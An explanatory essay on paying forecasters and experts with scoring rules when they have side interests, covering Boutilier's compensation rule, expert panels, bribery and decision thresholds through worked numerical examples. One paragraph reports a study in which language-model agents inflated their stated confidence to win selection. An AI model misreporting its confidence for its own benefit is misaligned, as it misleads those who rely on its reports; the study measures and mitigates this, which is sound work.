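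The result also holds only in the limit as γ becomes small, and how small γ must be for the approximation to be accurate depends on the belief. In the logarithmic example, the approximate shift at a belief of 0.5 is 0.10, and the exact shift is 0.096. At a belief of 0.10, the approximate shift is 0.036, and the exact shift is 0.051. With a smaller bonus of $2 × r, the approximate and exact shifts at 0.10 are 0.0036 and 0.0037.

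### Raising the stakes on accuracy

Since β is in the denominator, an obvious remedy is to pay more for accuracy. The table shows the effect on the two Brier examples. The last column assumes that the forecaster receives the score weight minus her Brier loss, so she never has to pay.

| Score weight | Shift from the $20 × r bonus | Width of the pool below 0.70 | Expected pay for honestly reporting 0.5 |
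|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.10 | 0.20 | $75 |
| $1,000 | 0.01 | 0.063 | $750 |
| $10,000 | 0.001 | 0.02 | $7,500 |

With the steady bonus, multiplying the score weight by ten cuts the error to a tenth. The pool's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the score weight, so halving the width takes four times the money. A flat entry fee could recover much of the cost without changing the incentives, but the forecaster would then sometimes lose money.

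Neither error reaches zero at any finite score weight, because only a constant bonus keeps the report honest whatever the forecaster believes. Wüthrich and colleagues prove a related limit for panels of experts. When outside interests are small, the unavoidable distortion of the decision is proportional to the size of the interest divided by the payment budget.

What more money can buy is a limit on the error. Boutilier derives one for an expert whose interests the decision-maker knows only approximately, and the argument applies to any side payoff. If no lie can bring in more than M, and the curvature of the generator is at least m everywhere, then

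|r − p| ≤ √(2M / (βm)).

The bound holds because a lie of size x costs at least ½βmx², and no one would pay more than M for it. This is true even if the side payoff jumps. For M = $4, β = $100 and the Brier score, the bound is 0.20, and a forecaster whose belief is just above 0.50 moves the report by about that much to clear the bar.

*Proper losses regret at least 1/2-order* (Bao and Takatsu, 2024) shows that no score in a broad class of strictly proper scores, which includes the Brier and logarithmic scores, can avoid the square root. If a report's expected score is within some small amount of the best possible, a bound on its distance from the true probability that holds for every belief can't shrink faster than the square root of that amount. The Brier score already achieves this rate.

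A designer can also make the score stricter where lies do harm, without widening the range of payments. Boutilier suggests giving the generator most of its curvature near the reports at which the decision changes, since a lie that doesn't change the decision does the decision-maker no harm. Suppose all payments have to fit within a range of $100. The $100 Brier score has a weighted curvature βG″ of 200 everywhere. A designer worried about the bar at 0.70 could stay within that range by setting the weighted curvature to 850 between 0.60 and 0.70 and 100 everywhere else. Reporting 0.70 then costs a forecaster with a belief p in that interval $425 × (0.70 − p)², so the pool starts at about 0.60 instead of 0.50. But the score is only half as strict elsewhere, so a steady bonus would move most other reports twice as far.

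### When only a few beliefs are possible

A large enough score does produce exact honesty if the forecaster can hold only a few different beliefs. Suppose her belief must be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, and the form accepts only those answers. The smallest possible lie is then 0.3, which costs her $100 × 0.3² = $9 under a Brier score with a weight of $100. A lie from 0.2 to 0.8 costs $36. If no lie can gain her more than $9, honesty is optimal. If the smallest lie gains her exactly $9, she is indifferent between it and the truth, and any higher weight makes the truth strictly better.

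In general, the score weight has to be at least the largest side gain divided by the smallest score loss from reporting one possible belief while holding another. That loss falls quickly as the list of possible beliefs gets longer. With the same $9 limit, beliefs in steps of 0.1 require a weight of $900, and beliefs in whole percentages require $90,000. These figures assume the worst case, in which raising the report by one step earns the full $9. The $20 × r bonus pays only $0.20 for each percentage point, so a weight of $2,000 is enough for beliefs and reports in whole percentages.

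Limiting the form to a few answers isn't enough to keep the forecaster honest if she can hold any belief. Suppose the form still offers only 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, but she believes the probability is 0.21. Reporting 0.5 instead of 0.2 costs her $8.40 in expected score, so a $9 bonus for reporting 0.5 is worth taking. If she believed 0.34, the same change would cost her only $0.60.

*Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2014) builds a safety margin of this kind into payments for customer reviews. In its example, Alice hires a plumber and sees either good or bad work. She puts the probability that another customer will be satisfied at 0.87 after good work and 0.39 after bad work. The review site pays her $1.54 if she and the other customer both leave positive reviews, $2.62 if both leave negative ones, and nothing if their reviews differ. If the work was good, she expects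 $1.34 from an honest review and $0.34 from a false one. If it was bad, she expects $1.60 from an honest review and $0.60 from a false one.

Telling the truth is better than lying by $1 in both cases, so she has no reason to lie for an outside benefit below $1, as long as she expects the other customer to be honest. Doubling both payments would double this margin. Some auction mechanisms use the same method when bidders' values come from a short list.

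### Penalties with a kink at the truth

Exact honesty would also be possible with a continuum of beliefs if the penalty were proportional to the size of the lie, however small. Suppose the forecaster paid $25 × |r − p|. Exaggerating by 0.01 would cost $0.25 but add only $0.20 to the $20 × r bonus, and larger exaggerations would lose money in the same proportion. Any penalty rate above the steepest slope of the bonus would be enough.

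Applying this penalty requires knowing p, but a scoring rule uses only the report and the outcome. Replacing p with the outcome, coded as 1 or 0, does not help because it gives another form of the improper rule Healy described.

No other outcome-based payment can make every lie cost at least k times its size either. Take two beliefs, p and r, and add the cost of reporting r when the belief is p to the cost of reporting p when the belief is r. The sum is (G′(r) − G′(p))(r − p), and it would have to be at least 2k|r − p|. The slope of G would therefore have to rise by at least 2k between any two beliefs, however close together. If we divide the range from 0.2 to 0.8 into a thousand steps, the slope must rise by at least 2,000k. More steps require a larger rise, without limit, but the slope is finite at both ends. Boutilier also states a bound for generators with this proportional penalty, but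 no convex function has the property at every belief, so the square-root bound is the one to rely on.

Proportional penalties can keep reports honest when there is evidence of the truth. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026) studies creditors who may inflate their claims on an estate that is too small to pay everyone. Courts demand evidence and punish fraud, so creditors face a cost for each false dollar they claim and for proving each true one. Honest claiming is optimal exactly when a false dollar costs at least as much as an extra dollar claimed could ever bring in, and a true dollar costs no more than the least an extra dollar claimed could bring in.

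Under one old rule for two creditors, each extra dollar claimed, up to the size of the estate, raises the award by 50 cents. If the estate is $100 and the creditors truthfully claim debts of $60 and $80, they receive $40 and $60. The first creditor could claim $80 instead and receive $50, but a penalty of 50 cents per false dollar would cancel the $10 gain. Zumer and colleagues cite an earlier model by Kartik in which the cost of lying is quadratic and is zero at the truth, like the Brier loss.

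Lovén and Tarkoma give a similar example with an auction operator who can raise revenue by altering the bids before calculating the payments. A penalty proportional to the total alteration keeps the operator honest if its rate exceeds the most revenue a unit of alteration could add. With a quadratic penalty, the operator would still alter the bids a little. An auditor with access to a record of the true bids could compare them with the bids the operator reported. There is usually no such record of a forecaster's belief, though an auditor could rerun a documented computer model and check whether the forecaster published the probability it produced.

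## Can a forecaster with a known interest be compensated into honesty?

A decision maker who knows exactly what a forecaster stands to gain from his decision can subtract that gain from her pay, rather than offer a score large enough to outweigh it. Boutilier worked out how to do this for an expert who cares what the decision maker does with her forecast.

In the model, the decision maker chooses from a fixed list the decision that would be best for him if the forecast were right. The expert knows which decision each report leads to, and the decision maker knows b(d,x), the benefit the expert gets from decision d when the outcome is x.

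Suppose the mayor moves his ceremony from the park to a banquet hall if the forecast chance of rain is at least 0.5, and the hall's owner pays the forecaster $4 when he does. Reporting r when she believes p costs her $100 × (r − p)² in expected score, so the kickback works like the $4 bonus for reaching a threshold. She reports exactly 0.5 whenever her belief is between 0.3 and 0.5, and the mayor rents the hall when an honest forecast would have kept the ceremony in the park.

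### Subtracting the benefit

Let d(r) be the decision that follows report r, and let S be any proper score. Boutilier's compensation rule pays

C(r,x) = S(r,x) − b(d(r),x).

The forecaster gets the benefit b from the decision and loses the same amount from her pay, so her total is S(r,x) and honesty is optimal. In the example, the mayor pays the Brier score and deducts $4 whenever the ceremony moves indoors. A forecaster who believes 0.45 can still get the kickback by reporting 0.5, but the $4 deduction cancels it and her expected score falls by $0.25.

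Boutilier also proves that every proper compensation rule is a proper score minus the benefit. If a payment C makes honesty optimal at every belief, then C plus the benefit is a proper score, so C is that score minus the benefit.

The proof holds even when the benefit changes abruptly with the report, as it does with the $4 jump at 0.5. With an exact deduction, a $1 Brier score keeps the forecaster honest just as a $100 one does. Without the deduction, no finite score weight deters every forecaster whose belief is just below the threshold from misreporting.

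The deduction has to match the benefit in the outcome that occurs. Suppose a division manager forecasts demand for a product, and her firm expands production if she reports at least a 0.5 chance of high demand. Expansion is worth $6 to her if demand is high and costs her $2 if demand is low. The firm should therefore deduct $6 if it expands and demand is high, and add $2 if it expands and demand is low. If it instead deducted the average benefit implied by her report, $8r − $2, where r is the reported probability of high demand, each extra point of reported probability would raise the deduction. Under a $100 Brier score, a manager who believes 0.70 would then report 0.66. Boutilier's informal description of the rule mentions deducting the expected benefit, which is safe only if the benefit is the same in every outcome.

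### What else the rule requires

The decision must not affect the event or whether anyone observes it. Rain, for example, doesn't depend on where the mayor holds his ceremony. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) singles out this independence as a restriction of Boutilier's model and shows what can go wrong without it. In its example, a company will invest in either solar or wind power, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. The current forecasts are 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. An expert with no stake in either technology agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If she reports this, the company chooses wind, nobody learns how solar would have done, and she earns nothing for her correction. If she reports 1/3 for solar but falsely says wind has no chance, the company chooses solar and she expects to earn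 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast.

The example in Boutilier's 2012 conference version may not meet this requirement. A strategy officer asks a division head to forecast demand for a new product before deciding whether to develop it. If the officer abandons the product, there may be no demand to observe and so no way to score the forecast. *Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs* (Cowgill, 2026) avoids this problem by having the manager forecast demand for an existing product. The firm will observe that demand whether or not it expands.

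Someone must also be able to make the deduction. Lovén and Tarkoma study cases in which nobody can, because the score comes from a public benchmark or a supervisor's audit standard, which the party granting approval does not control. That party can change only the decision rule.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, tested Boutilier's rule on language models. Six AI agents each offered a contribution to a task and stated their confidence in it, and a platform selected the two with the highest stated confidence. The agents were told they would benefit from being selected. With that benefit and no scoring rule, stated confidence rose by 0.218 compared with a neutral request, and 95.8% of the agents that could cross the selection cutoff by changing their report did so. Adding a Brier score cut the rise to 0.070, but 51.6% of the agents that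 could cross the cutoff still did.

They then gave the agents a tool that listed the expected payoff of each permitted report, and let them choose. Under the Brier score alone, reports differed from the agents' earlier beliefs by 0.325 on average, and 75.3% crossed the cutoff. When the platform also deducted the selection benefit from the payment, the average difference was 0.007 and only 2.1% crossed. The tool may have made the plain Brier score perform worse, since it also showed agents which false report had the highest expected payoff. The test was favourable to the adjusted payment because the platform set the benefit and knew exactly how much to deduct.

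The design also deals with outcomes that are expensive to check. The platform can check a random tenth of the contributions and pay ten times the usual score on those. The expected payment is unchanged, but actual payments vary much more.

### Getting the forecaster to take part

An honest forecaster may still expect to lose money, and would then rather not forecast at all. Suppose the mayor pays a flat fee of $25, minus the Brier loss, minus $4 if the ceremony moves indoors. If she believes the chance of rain is 0.6, she expects to lose $24 on the score and $4 on the deduction, which is $3 more than the fee. She expects a net loss at every belief from 0.5 up to 0.7.

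Boutilier uses "weak participation" to mean that the expected payment for an honest report is never negative. This requires the generator G(p) to be at least as large as the forecaster's benefit from the decision her honest report triggers. A fee of $29 is just enough to meet this condition here.

Even that may not persuade her, because she might get a better decision by staying silent. Strong participation requires that forecasting never leave her worse off than her favourite decision would, whatever she thinks the mayor would do without her, so G(p) must be at least the value of that decision at every belief. She always prefers the hall, so her total must be at least $4.

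The $29 fee satisfies both conditions, but other fees can satisfy only the first. Suppose the mayor instead pays $49 if it rains and $9 if it stays dry. This change depends only on the weather, so it doesn't affect her best report. Her expected total becomes $100 × (p − 0.3)², which is enough for weak participation. But if she believes the chance of rain is 0.3, she expects to earn $0 from an honest forecast. If she also thinks the mayor will book the hall when he has no forecast, she can stay silent and collect $4.

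The weaker condition can be much cheaper to meet. At a belief of 0.2, the mayor expects to pay her $1 under the split fee and $13 under the flat one.

The cheapest rule that satisfies strong participation pays the forecaster the difference between what her favourite decision would have given her and what the actual decision gave her. She gets $4 if the ceremony stays in the park and nothing if it moves. She ends up with $4 whatever she reports, so she has no reason either to lie or to tell the truth. A $1 Brier score with a $4.25 fee and the usual deduction gives her a reason to tell the truth at little extra cost. If her beliefs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, it costs the mayor about $2.08 on average, compared with $10.33 for the $100 score with the $29 fee.

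In general, strong participation may require compensation as large as the biggest difference that a change of decision could make to the forecaster's payoff in any one outcome. The mayor only has to count decisions he might take. If he would never use the stadium, he owes her nothing for not choosing it, however much she wants him to.

Whether honesty is worth paying for depends on how much the mayor loses from a wrong choice. Suppose he loses $1,000 if he holds the ceremony in the park and it rains, or if he rents the hall and it stays dry. Without the deduction, the forecaster's lies cost him $40 on average when her beliefs are spread evenly. If he introduces the deduction, he must raise her fee by $4 to keep her willing, which costs him $4 each time the ceremony stays in the park, or $2 on average. If his losses were $10 instead of $1,000, the lies would cost him only $0.40 on average,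 and he would do better to tolerate them.

Boutilier therefore recommends experts whose interests match the decision maker's or are small by comparison, or who can't refuse to give a forecast, such as employees whose managers require one. In the 2012 version, Boutilier argues that organisations often meet these conditions, since employees broadly share the firm's goals and outside consultants usually care little about any one decision. That seems optimistic for a division head forecasting the success of her own project.

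Paying for complete honesty can cost more than it is worth when payments can't depend on the outcome. Krishna and Morgan (2004), in *Contracting for Information under Imperfect Commitment*, study an agent who observes a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely in their main example. The decision maker wants to take an action equal to that number, the agent wants the action to be higher by a known amount b, and each loses the square of the distance between the action and their ideal. The decision maker can induce complete honesty by paying 2b × (1 − report). With b = 0.1, the payment falls from 0.2 for a report of 0 to nothing for a report of 1, which offsets the agent's reason to exaggerate.

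The principal, however, always does better to accept vague reports about the highest numbers than to pay for honesty over the whole range. To keep the agent honest near the top, he would have to pay more for every lower report too, since otherwise an agent with a low number would exaggerate. In the example, the best contract pays for exact information over at most the lowest quarter of the range.

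### Keeping the threshold secret

The mayor doesn't have to announce his threshold in advance. He can publish the score and promise to deduct $4 if the ceremony moves indoors. The forecaster then knows that the decision can't change her total, so she has no use for the threshold. She only needs to be able to check afterwards where he held the ceremony.

Secrecy without the deduction doesn't work nearly as well. Suppose the mayor pays only the $100 Brier score, and the forecaster thinks his threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. Within that range, raising her report by 0.01 raises her chance of the kickback by five percentage points, which is worth $0.20. This is the same to her as a bonus of $20 × r, so if her belief is between 0.35 and 0.5, she reports 0.10 more than she believes. If her belief is between 0.5 and 0.6, she reports 0.6.

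Her largest exaggeration is now 0.10 instead of 0.20, and no lie gains her more than $1. If the true threshold is 0.5, the mayor now wrongly books the hall when her belief is between 0.4 and 0.5, rather than between 0.3 and 0.5. Boutilier reaches the same general conclusion, that an undisclosed policy reduces the incentive to misreport but doesn't remove it. A mayor who holds a ceremony every month will also find it hard to keep the threshold secret, since each forecast and decision narrows the range of possible values.

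### When the mayor knows the interest only roughly

If the mayor deducts the wrong amount, he either leaves part of the kickback in place or overcorrects. The table uses his $1,000 losses, and the last column again assumes that beliefs are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

| Deduction for moving indoors | Beliefs misreported | Report | Mayor's largest expected loss | Mayor's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
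| None | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.5 | $400 | $40 |
| $3 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.5 | $200 | $10 |
| $4 | None | Honest | $0 | $0 |
| $5 | 0.5 to 0.6 | Just below 0.5 | $200 | $10 |

An error of $1 in either direction leaves a band of beliefs 0.1 wide in which the forecaster lies, because $100 × 0.1² is $1. She lies only when her belief is near the threshold, where the mayor is almost indifferent between the park and the hall, and this limits the losses. Cutting the error from $4 to $1 halves the width of the band and the largest loss, and cuts the average loss to a quarter.

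Boutilier calls a decision maker δ-certain if they can place each of the expert's benefits within a range no wider than δ. If the decision maker deducts a figure within the range for each benefit, the expert can gain at most 2δ by lying. This limit falls to δ under a uniform rule, Boutilier's term for deducting the figure at the same relative position in every range, such as the midpoint.

The factor of two arises when the forecaster also cares about the park, because the mayor's errors on the two options can add together. Say he knows that the hall is worth between $3 and $5 to her and the park between −$1 and $1, so δ is $2. He deducts $3 for the hall and $1 for the park. If the true values are $5 and −$1, he has undercharged her by $2 for the hall and overcharged her by $2 for the park, so she gains $4 by switching the decision from the park to the hall. If he deducts the midpoints instead,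 $4 and $0, each error is at most $1 and she can gain at most $2.

Putting these limits on the gain into the square-root bound shows how far the report can move. If m is the smallest curvature of the generator, with the score weight included, then

|r − p| ≤ √(4δ/m) in general, and |r − p| ≤ √(2δ/m) under a uniform rule.

The $100 Brier score has m = 200. With δ = $2, the forecaster's report is within 0.20 of their belief, or within about 0.14 under the midpoint rule.

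In the 2012 version, Boutilier defends the assumption of rough knowledge by arguing that a strategy officer will nearly always have some idea of what a project is worth to the head of the division. He also makes the sensible point that the officer can use the bounds to decide how much effort to spend on learning more.

If the mayor doesn't know the size of the kickback, deducting its average won't restore exact honesty. Suppose it is equally likely to be $3 or $5, and he deducts $4. A forecaster promised $5 then exaggerates when her belief is just below 0.5, and one promised $3 understates when her belief is just above 0.5. Cowgill shows that no payment based on the belief report alone can ensure exact honesty when the interest is private. If a forecaster with any belief could have either of two stakes, exact honesty requires that the decision not depend on the report, however close together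 the two stakes are.

### The linear bound

Boutilier also gives bounds of 2δ/m and δ/m, without the square root. These would be much tighter, but they require robustness, a proportional penalty for lying that no generator, smooth or not, can impose at every belief.

The 2012 version keeps the condition. Both versions also wrongly say that strong convexity, meaning curvature of at least m everywhere, guarantees the condition. Suppose the mayor knows that the kickback is between $3 and $4 and deducts $3, but it is actually $4. With the Brier score's curvature of 200, the linear bound for a uniform rule would limit the change in the forecaster's report to 0.005, but she moves it by up to 0.1, as the square-root bound allows.

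The 2011 version also gives a recipe for choosing the curvature needed to keep the decision maker's loss below a target, and a corollary applies the same figures to smooth generators. For a target of $100, the recipe gives a curvature of about 40 near the mayor's threshold, so the $100 Brier score should be more than strict enough. But a forecaster who believes 0.41 still reports 0.5, which costs the mayor $180 on average. To meet the target, the mayor must narrow the band to 0.05, which takes a curvature of 800, or a $400 Brier score. Halving the target would quadruple the curvature needed. The 2012 version drops the corollary and says only that the result can be adapted.

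The mayor can make the penalty proportional to the lie at his threshold, the one place he needs it, by using a generator with a sharp corner there. Suppose he pays $100 if the report is at least 0.5 and it rains, $100 if the report is lower and it stays dry, and nothing otherwise, still deducting $3 for the hall. If the forecaster believes 0.49, an honest report earns her $51 on average. Crossing the threshold would earn her an average of $49 plus the $1 he failed to deduct, so she stays honest. She gains by misreporting only if her belief is between 0.495 and 0.5, and the mayor's largest expected loss falls from $200 to $10.

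This payment is proper but not strictly proper, so the mayor learns only which side of 0.5 the forecaster's belief is on. That is all he needs to choose between the park and the hall, but someone using a different threshold would learn much less from the same forecast.

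## What can be achieved when the interest is private or comes from a bribe?

The mayor could deduct the kickback because he knew at least roughly what it was worth. A decision maker often doesn't know which advisers have an interest, how large it is, or in which direction it would push their advice. Wüthrich and colleagues study this problem using the example of a city that asks experts how likely an extreme storm is within five years, then decides how much to spend on flood barriers. An expert with ties to a construction company may want the city to spend more, while one who owns property near the site may want it to spend less.

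They describe their paper as the first in the elicitation literature to formalise the problem, although Boutilier's model of known interests is older.

### The model

There are n experts. Each has a belief p and makes a report r, and the city uses the reports to choose how much to spend. Once everyone knows whether the storm came, the city pays each expert an amount that depends on the reports and the outcome. No payment is negative, and together they never exceed a budget β. Each expert also gains c dollars for every dollar the city spends. The city doesn't know c, which is negative for an expert who loses from the barriers. The sizes of all these interests, ignoring their signs, add up to at most γ. (In this section, β and γ are totals for the whole panel.)

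The city has a target, f, which is the amount it would spend if it knew everyone's true belief. In the main example, in millions of dollars, the target is

f = 30 + 100 × (average belief).

The formula's slope, ℓ, is 100. The city may apply this formula to the reports or use another decision rule, F, perhaps one that allows for exaggeration. The payments must still form a strictly proper score, so that an expert with no interest tells the truth. This excludes the compensation rule for known interests, which would deduct a gain that a disinterested expert never receives and so give that expert a reason to lie.

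### Why no budget is large enough

Suppose the city applies its formula to a single expert's report and has a payment budget of $5 million. The expert gains 5 cents for each dollar spent. Moving her report from 0 to 1 raises spending by $100 million, which is worth $5 million to her.

The scale can be divided into four steps of 0.25. On each step, an expert whose belief is at the bottom loses expected pay by reporting the top, and an expert whose belief is at the top loses expected pay by reporting the bottom. These two losses add up to the width of the step times the rise in the generator's slope across it. Because payments lie between $0 and $5 million, the slope can rise by at most $10 million over the whole scale, so the losses for all four steps add up to at most $2.5 million. The gains from moving up the four steps add up to $5 million.

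So there is at least one step where exaggerating leaves the expert at least $625,000 better off. An honest report earns her the highest expected pay, so she can gain from exaggerating only by raising the city's spending. She gets 5 cents per dollar spent, so to gain that much she has to raise spending by at least $12.5 million.

A larger budget makes the profitable lie smaller but doesn't eliminate it. With $500 million available to pay her, the same argument with 400 steps shows that for some belief, her lie raises spending by at least $125,000.

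Changing the decision rule doesn't solve the problem either. If F differs from the target at some beliefs, the city spends the wrong amount there even when every expert is disinterested and honest. If F equals the target, an interested expert can manipulate it. So no finite budget guarantees the right decision, unless the target ignores the experts' beliefs. This is a worst-case result, and the decision may still be right at many beliefs.

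For a panel, the size of the unavoidable error depends on how strongly the target responds to beliefs. Imagine changing k experts' reports one at a time, in random order, each by at most δ, and adding up the resulting changes in the target, ignoring their signs. Let Λ(k,δ) be the largest average total that any choice of starting reports and changes can produce. Wüthrich and colleagues prove that, whatever the mechanism, there are beliefs and interests for which every equilibrium has an error of at least

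|F(r) − f(p)| ≥ (1/16) · max Λ(k,δ)² / [kδ(β/γ) ln(3k) + kΛ(k,δ)],

where the maximum is over k and δ. For small interests, this is approximately γ/(16β) times the target's sensitivity, which is the largest value of Λ(k,δ)²/[kδ ln(3k)].

A larger budget stops helping if the target jumps by some amount d. A tiny change in one report can then move the target by d, so Λ(1,δ) is at least d however small δ is. As δ shrinks, the budget drops out of the formula, leaving d²/(16d) = d/16. A city that wants to build either a $32 million barrier or nothing will therefore be wrong by at least $2 million in some cases, whatever its budget and however small the interest.

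The actual error can be much larger. If the city keeps the jump, an expert whose belief is just below the threshold can trigger the full $32 million. If the city replaces the jump with a steep but continuous rule, it must miss its target by at least $16 million at some beliefs near the threshold.

### Why more experts can help

Now suppose the city applies its original formula to the reports of n experts and splits the budget equally between them. Each receives β/n, minus β/n times the squared error. Overstating by x costs an expert (β/n)x² in expected pay. It raises spending by ℓx/n, which is worth cℓx/n to her. By the shift formula for a single forecaster, her best exaggeration is

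x = cℓ/(2β).

Adding experts reduces each one's pay for accuracy and each one's influence on the decision by the same proportion, so the number of experts does not affect the balance between the two.

Each exaggeration raises spending by ℓx/n, so the total error is ℓ² times the sum of the interests, divided by 2βn. Its size is at most

γℓ²/(2βn).

With 20 experts, a $5 million budget and interests totalling 5 cents per dollar, this comes to $2.5 million. An expert who holds the whole interest overstates by 0.50, while 20 experts who share it equally each overstate by 0.025. The effect on spending is the same in both cases, as long as no report reaches the end of the scale.

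| Experts | Largest payment to each | Largest error in spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 million | $50 million |
| 20 | $250,000 | $2.5 million |
| 100 | $50,000 | $0.5 million |

In the table, the total interest stays fixed as the panel grows. If every new expert adds another 5 cents of interest in the same direction, γ grows as fast as n, and the error can be $50 million with any number of experts. A city therefore gains no protection by consulting a hundred engineers who all work for barrier builders. It would do better to include some property owners, since opposing interests cancel in the average.

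Spreading the budget over more experts also weakens each expert's incentive to do research, a drawback that Wüthrich and colleagues acknowledge but leave out of their model. If a study is equally likely to move an expert's belief from 0.5 to 0.4 or to 0.6, doing it raises her expected pay by 1% of her largest possible payment. With a $5 million budget, that is $2,500 on a panel of 20 and $500 on a panel of 100.

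### Rewarding accuracy where it matters

The formula above responds equally to every report, but other targets respond only within a certain range. For these, Wüthrich and colleagues propose an adaptive payment rule, which puts more of the reward for accuracy where the decision is most sensitive. For one expert, its generator has the curvature

G″(r) = (β/6) · [1 + |f′(r)| / A],

where A is the total of |f′| over the whole scale. The first term penalises lies equally everywhere, which keeps the rule strictly proper. The second adds to the penalty in proportion to the target's slope. With several experts, the rule uses the steepest slope that any combination of the others' reports could produce. Boutilier had a similar idea for a single expert whose report determines a choice between a few options.

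Suppose the city treats reports below 0.4 as 0.4 and reports above 0.6 as 0.6, then averages them. It raises spending from $30 million to $130 million as the average goes from 0.4 to 0.6, a slope of 500, or $5 million for each 0.01. With 20 experts who have the same interest and budget as before, and equal Brier payments, an expert who believes 0.45 can report 0.575. If all 20 believe 0.45 and report 0.575, the city overspends by $62.5 million.

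When both rules are scaled to the same largest payment, the adaptive rule is three times as strict as the Brier score between 0.4 and 0.6 and half as strict elsewhere. An expert who believes the probability is 0.45 now reports about 0.49, and the overspending falls to about $21 million.

For targets without jumps, the error under the adaptive rule is at most

6(γ/β) · ∇, where ∇ = n × (total slope) × (steepest slope),

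and both slopes describe how spending responds to a single expert's report. For the original flood formula, each is ℓ/n, so ∇ = ℓ²/n and the bound is 6γℓ²/(βn). The result doesn't require the experts to reach an equilibrium. It covers any report that is a best response to some reasonable view of what the others will do.

Wüthrich and colleagues call this bound tight up to a logarithmic factor for average-based targets, where each report may count only within a limited range. "Tight" here refers to how the error changes with the interests, budget, slope and number of experts, and the actual dollar amounts are far apart. With 20 experts in the original flood example, the lower bound on the error of any mechanism is about $61,000, while the adaptive rule guarantees only that the error is at most $30 million. With ordinary Brier payments, the error is at most $2.5 million.

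For that target, the adaptive rule is worse than the Brier payments. The slope is the same everywhere, so concentrating the reward in one region wouldn't help, and the published formula reduces to a Brier score with a sixth of the weight. The low weight keeps payments within the budget for every target the rule covers, but a city with this target doesn't need one that low.

### Why a briber can be deterred

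So far the experts have had interests of their own. Suppose instead that they have none, and a construction company that makes a 5% profit on the city's spending offers them a share of that profit. The experts would exaggerate as much for this money as for an equal interest they already had, but the company has to decide whether the offer is worth making.

With 20 experts and $5 million in Brier payments, a bribe totalling 1 cent per dollar of spending raises spending by $0.5 million and the company's profit, before paying the bribe, by $25,000. But the company owes the bribe on everything the city spends, including the $30 million the city would have spent anyway. The bribe costs at least $305,000, so the company does better to offer nothing.

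The company still loses money with a smaller bribe, because halving the bribe halves the extra spending and roughly halves the cost. An expert who happens to own shares worth 1 cent per dollar of spending raises spending by the same $0.5 million, but nobody has to pay to create her interest. The prospect of a loss can therefore deter the company from offering a bribe, but it doesn't change the expert's incentives.

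If the company earns v per dollar and the city always spends at least m, Brier payments deter every bribe of this kind when

β ≥ vℓ²/(2nm).

In the example, this requires about $8.3 million for one expert and $417,000 for 20. Wüthrich and colleagues' general guarantee for the adaptive rule requires $100 million for one expert, $5 million for 20 and $1 million for 100. They also prove that if the budget is too small, every equilibrium in some cases involves a bribe that changes the decision. For 20 experts, this result applies only to budgets below about $3,000. An earlier preprint by Wüthrich and colleagues put the threshold twice as high, but it depended on the company's profit and the target's sensitivity in the same way.

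The city's minimum spending is essential to this result. If the company could offer a share of only the spending above $30 million, bribery would be profitable whenever the average belief was low enough, which means below 0.025 with 20 experts and a $5 million budget. A larger budget would lower this threshold, but never to zero.

A company that knew an expert's belief and could see her report would have an even cheaper option, which the model excludes. It could pay one of the 20 experts to overstate by 0.1, which would raise spending by $0.5 million and be worth $25,000 to the company. The lie costs the expert only $2,500 in expected pay, so any bribe between those two amounts would leave both better off. No finite budget prevents this kind of bribe, because the company can always pay for a smaller exaggeration.

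### A simulated lender

Wüthrich and colleagues also use a simulation to estimate what their scheme would be worth to a lender that asks a borrower's neighbours how likely he is to repay. The simulation uses data from a study they ran with Makerere University in Uganda, in which 79 farmers received loans of about $80 and 85% repaid in full. The study didn't use adaptive payments.

The simulated lender earns 20% interest on a repaid loan and loses the whole amount otherwise. Lending the full amount to everyone earns an average of 2 cents per dollar. If the lender uses the neighbours' reports, it earns 1.86 cents after paying for them with 10 neighbours per borrower, 3.75 cents with 500 and 4 cents with 1,000. With a less responsive lending rule, even 10 neighbours are enough for the lender to earn more than it would by lending to everyone.

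The simulation sets the budget high enough to deter a briber who gains 10% of the loan, then assumes that every report is true, so it doesn't test whether people would be honest. The payments would also be tiny. Interest on an $80 loan averages at most $13.60, so 500 neighbours would receive less than 3 cents each.

### Other limits of the model

The model assumes that each expert's interest is proportional to spending. Suppose instead that one of the 20 experts will win a contract worth $10,000 if spending reaches $80 million, and she knows that the other reports leave spending just short of that. With a $5 million Brier budget, she would overstate by up to 0.20, adding up to $1 million to spending. On a panel of 100, she would overstate by up to 0.45, because she has less pay to lose, and could still add about $450,000. The error she can cause falls only with the square root of the number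 of experts.

In the model, the experts' private information and interests are also independent of one another. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed that an auction seller who knows how bidders' private values are related can use one bidder's report to check another's. Wüthrich and colleagues point out that their city can't do this, because it doesn't know the relevant probabilities and can't learn anything about an expert's interest from her belief. A city that knew several of its advisers held shares in the same company might be able to do better.

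Finally, these results assume that each expert acts alone. If the 20 experts agreed to maximise their combined payoff, each would consider the whole panel's interest, not only her own. With interests totalling 5 cents per dollar, each would overstate by 0.50, instead of by 0.025 on average. The error would be $50 million, the same as with a single expert, and deterring a briber would again take a budget of about $8.3 million.

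## How should a decision maker act on a report that also triggers its decision?

The mayor could cancel the kickback because he controlled the forecaster's pay. Suppose instead that a weather service pays her the $100 Brier score, and the mayor can choose only how high a forecast he needs before he books the hall. The hall's owner still gives her $4 if the mayor books it. With the old threshold of 0.5, the mayor books the hall too often, because she raises her forecast to 0.5 even when her belief is as low as 0.3.

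The mayor can fix this by raising the threshold to 0.7. If the forecaster believes 0.5, reporting 0.7 lowers her expected score by $4, exactly the value of the kickback. If her belief is lower, the lie costs her more than $4, so she reports honestly and the ceremony stays in the park. If her belief is between 0.5 and 0.7, the lie costs her less than $4, so she reports 0.7 and he books the hall. Those reports are too high, but the mayor always makes the choice he would have made knowing her belief.

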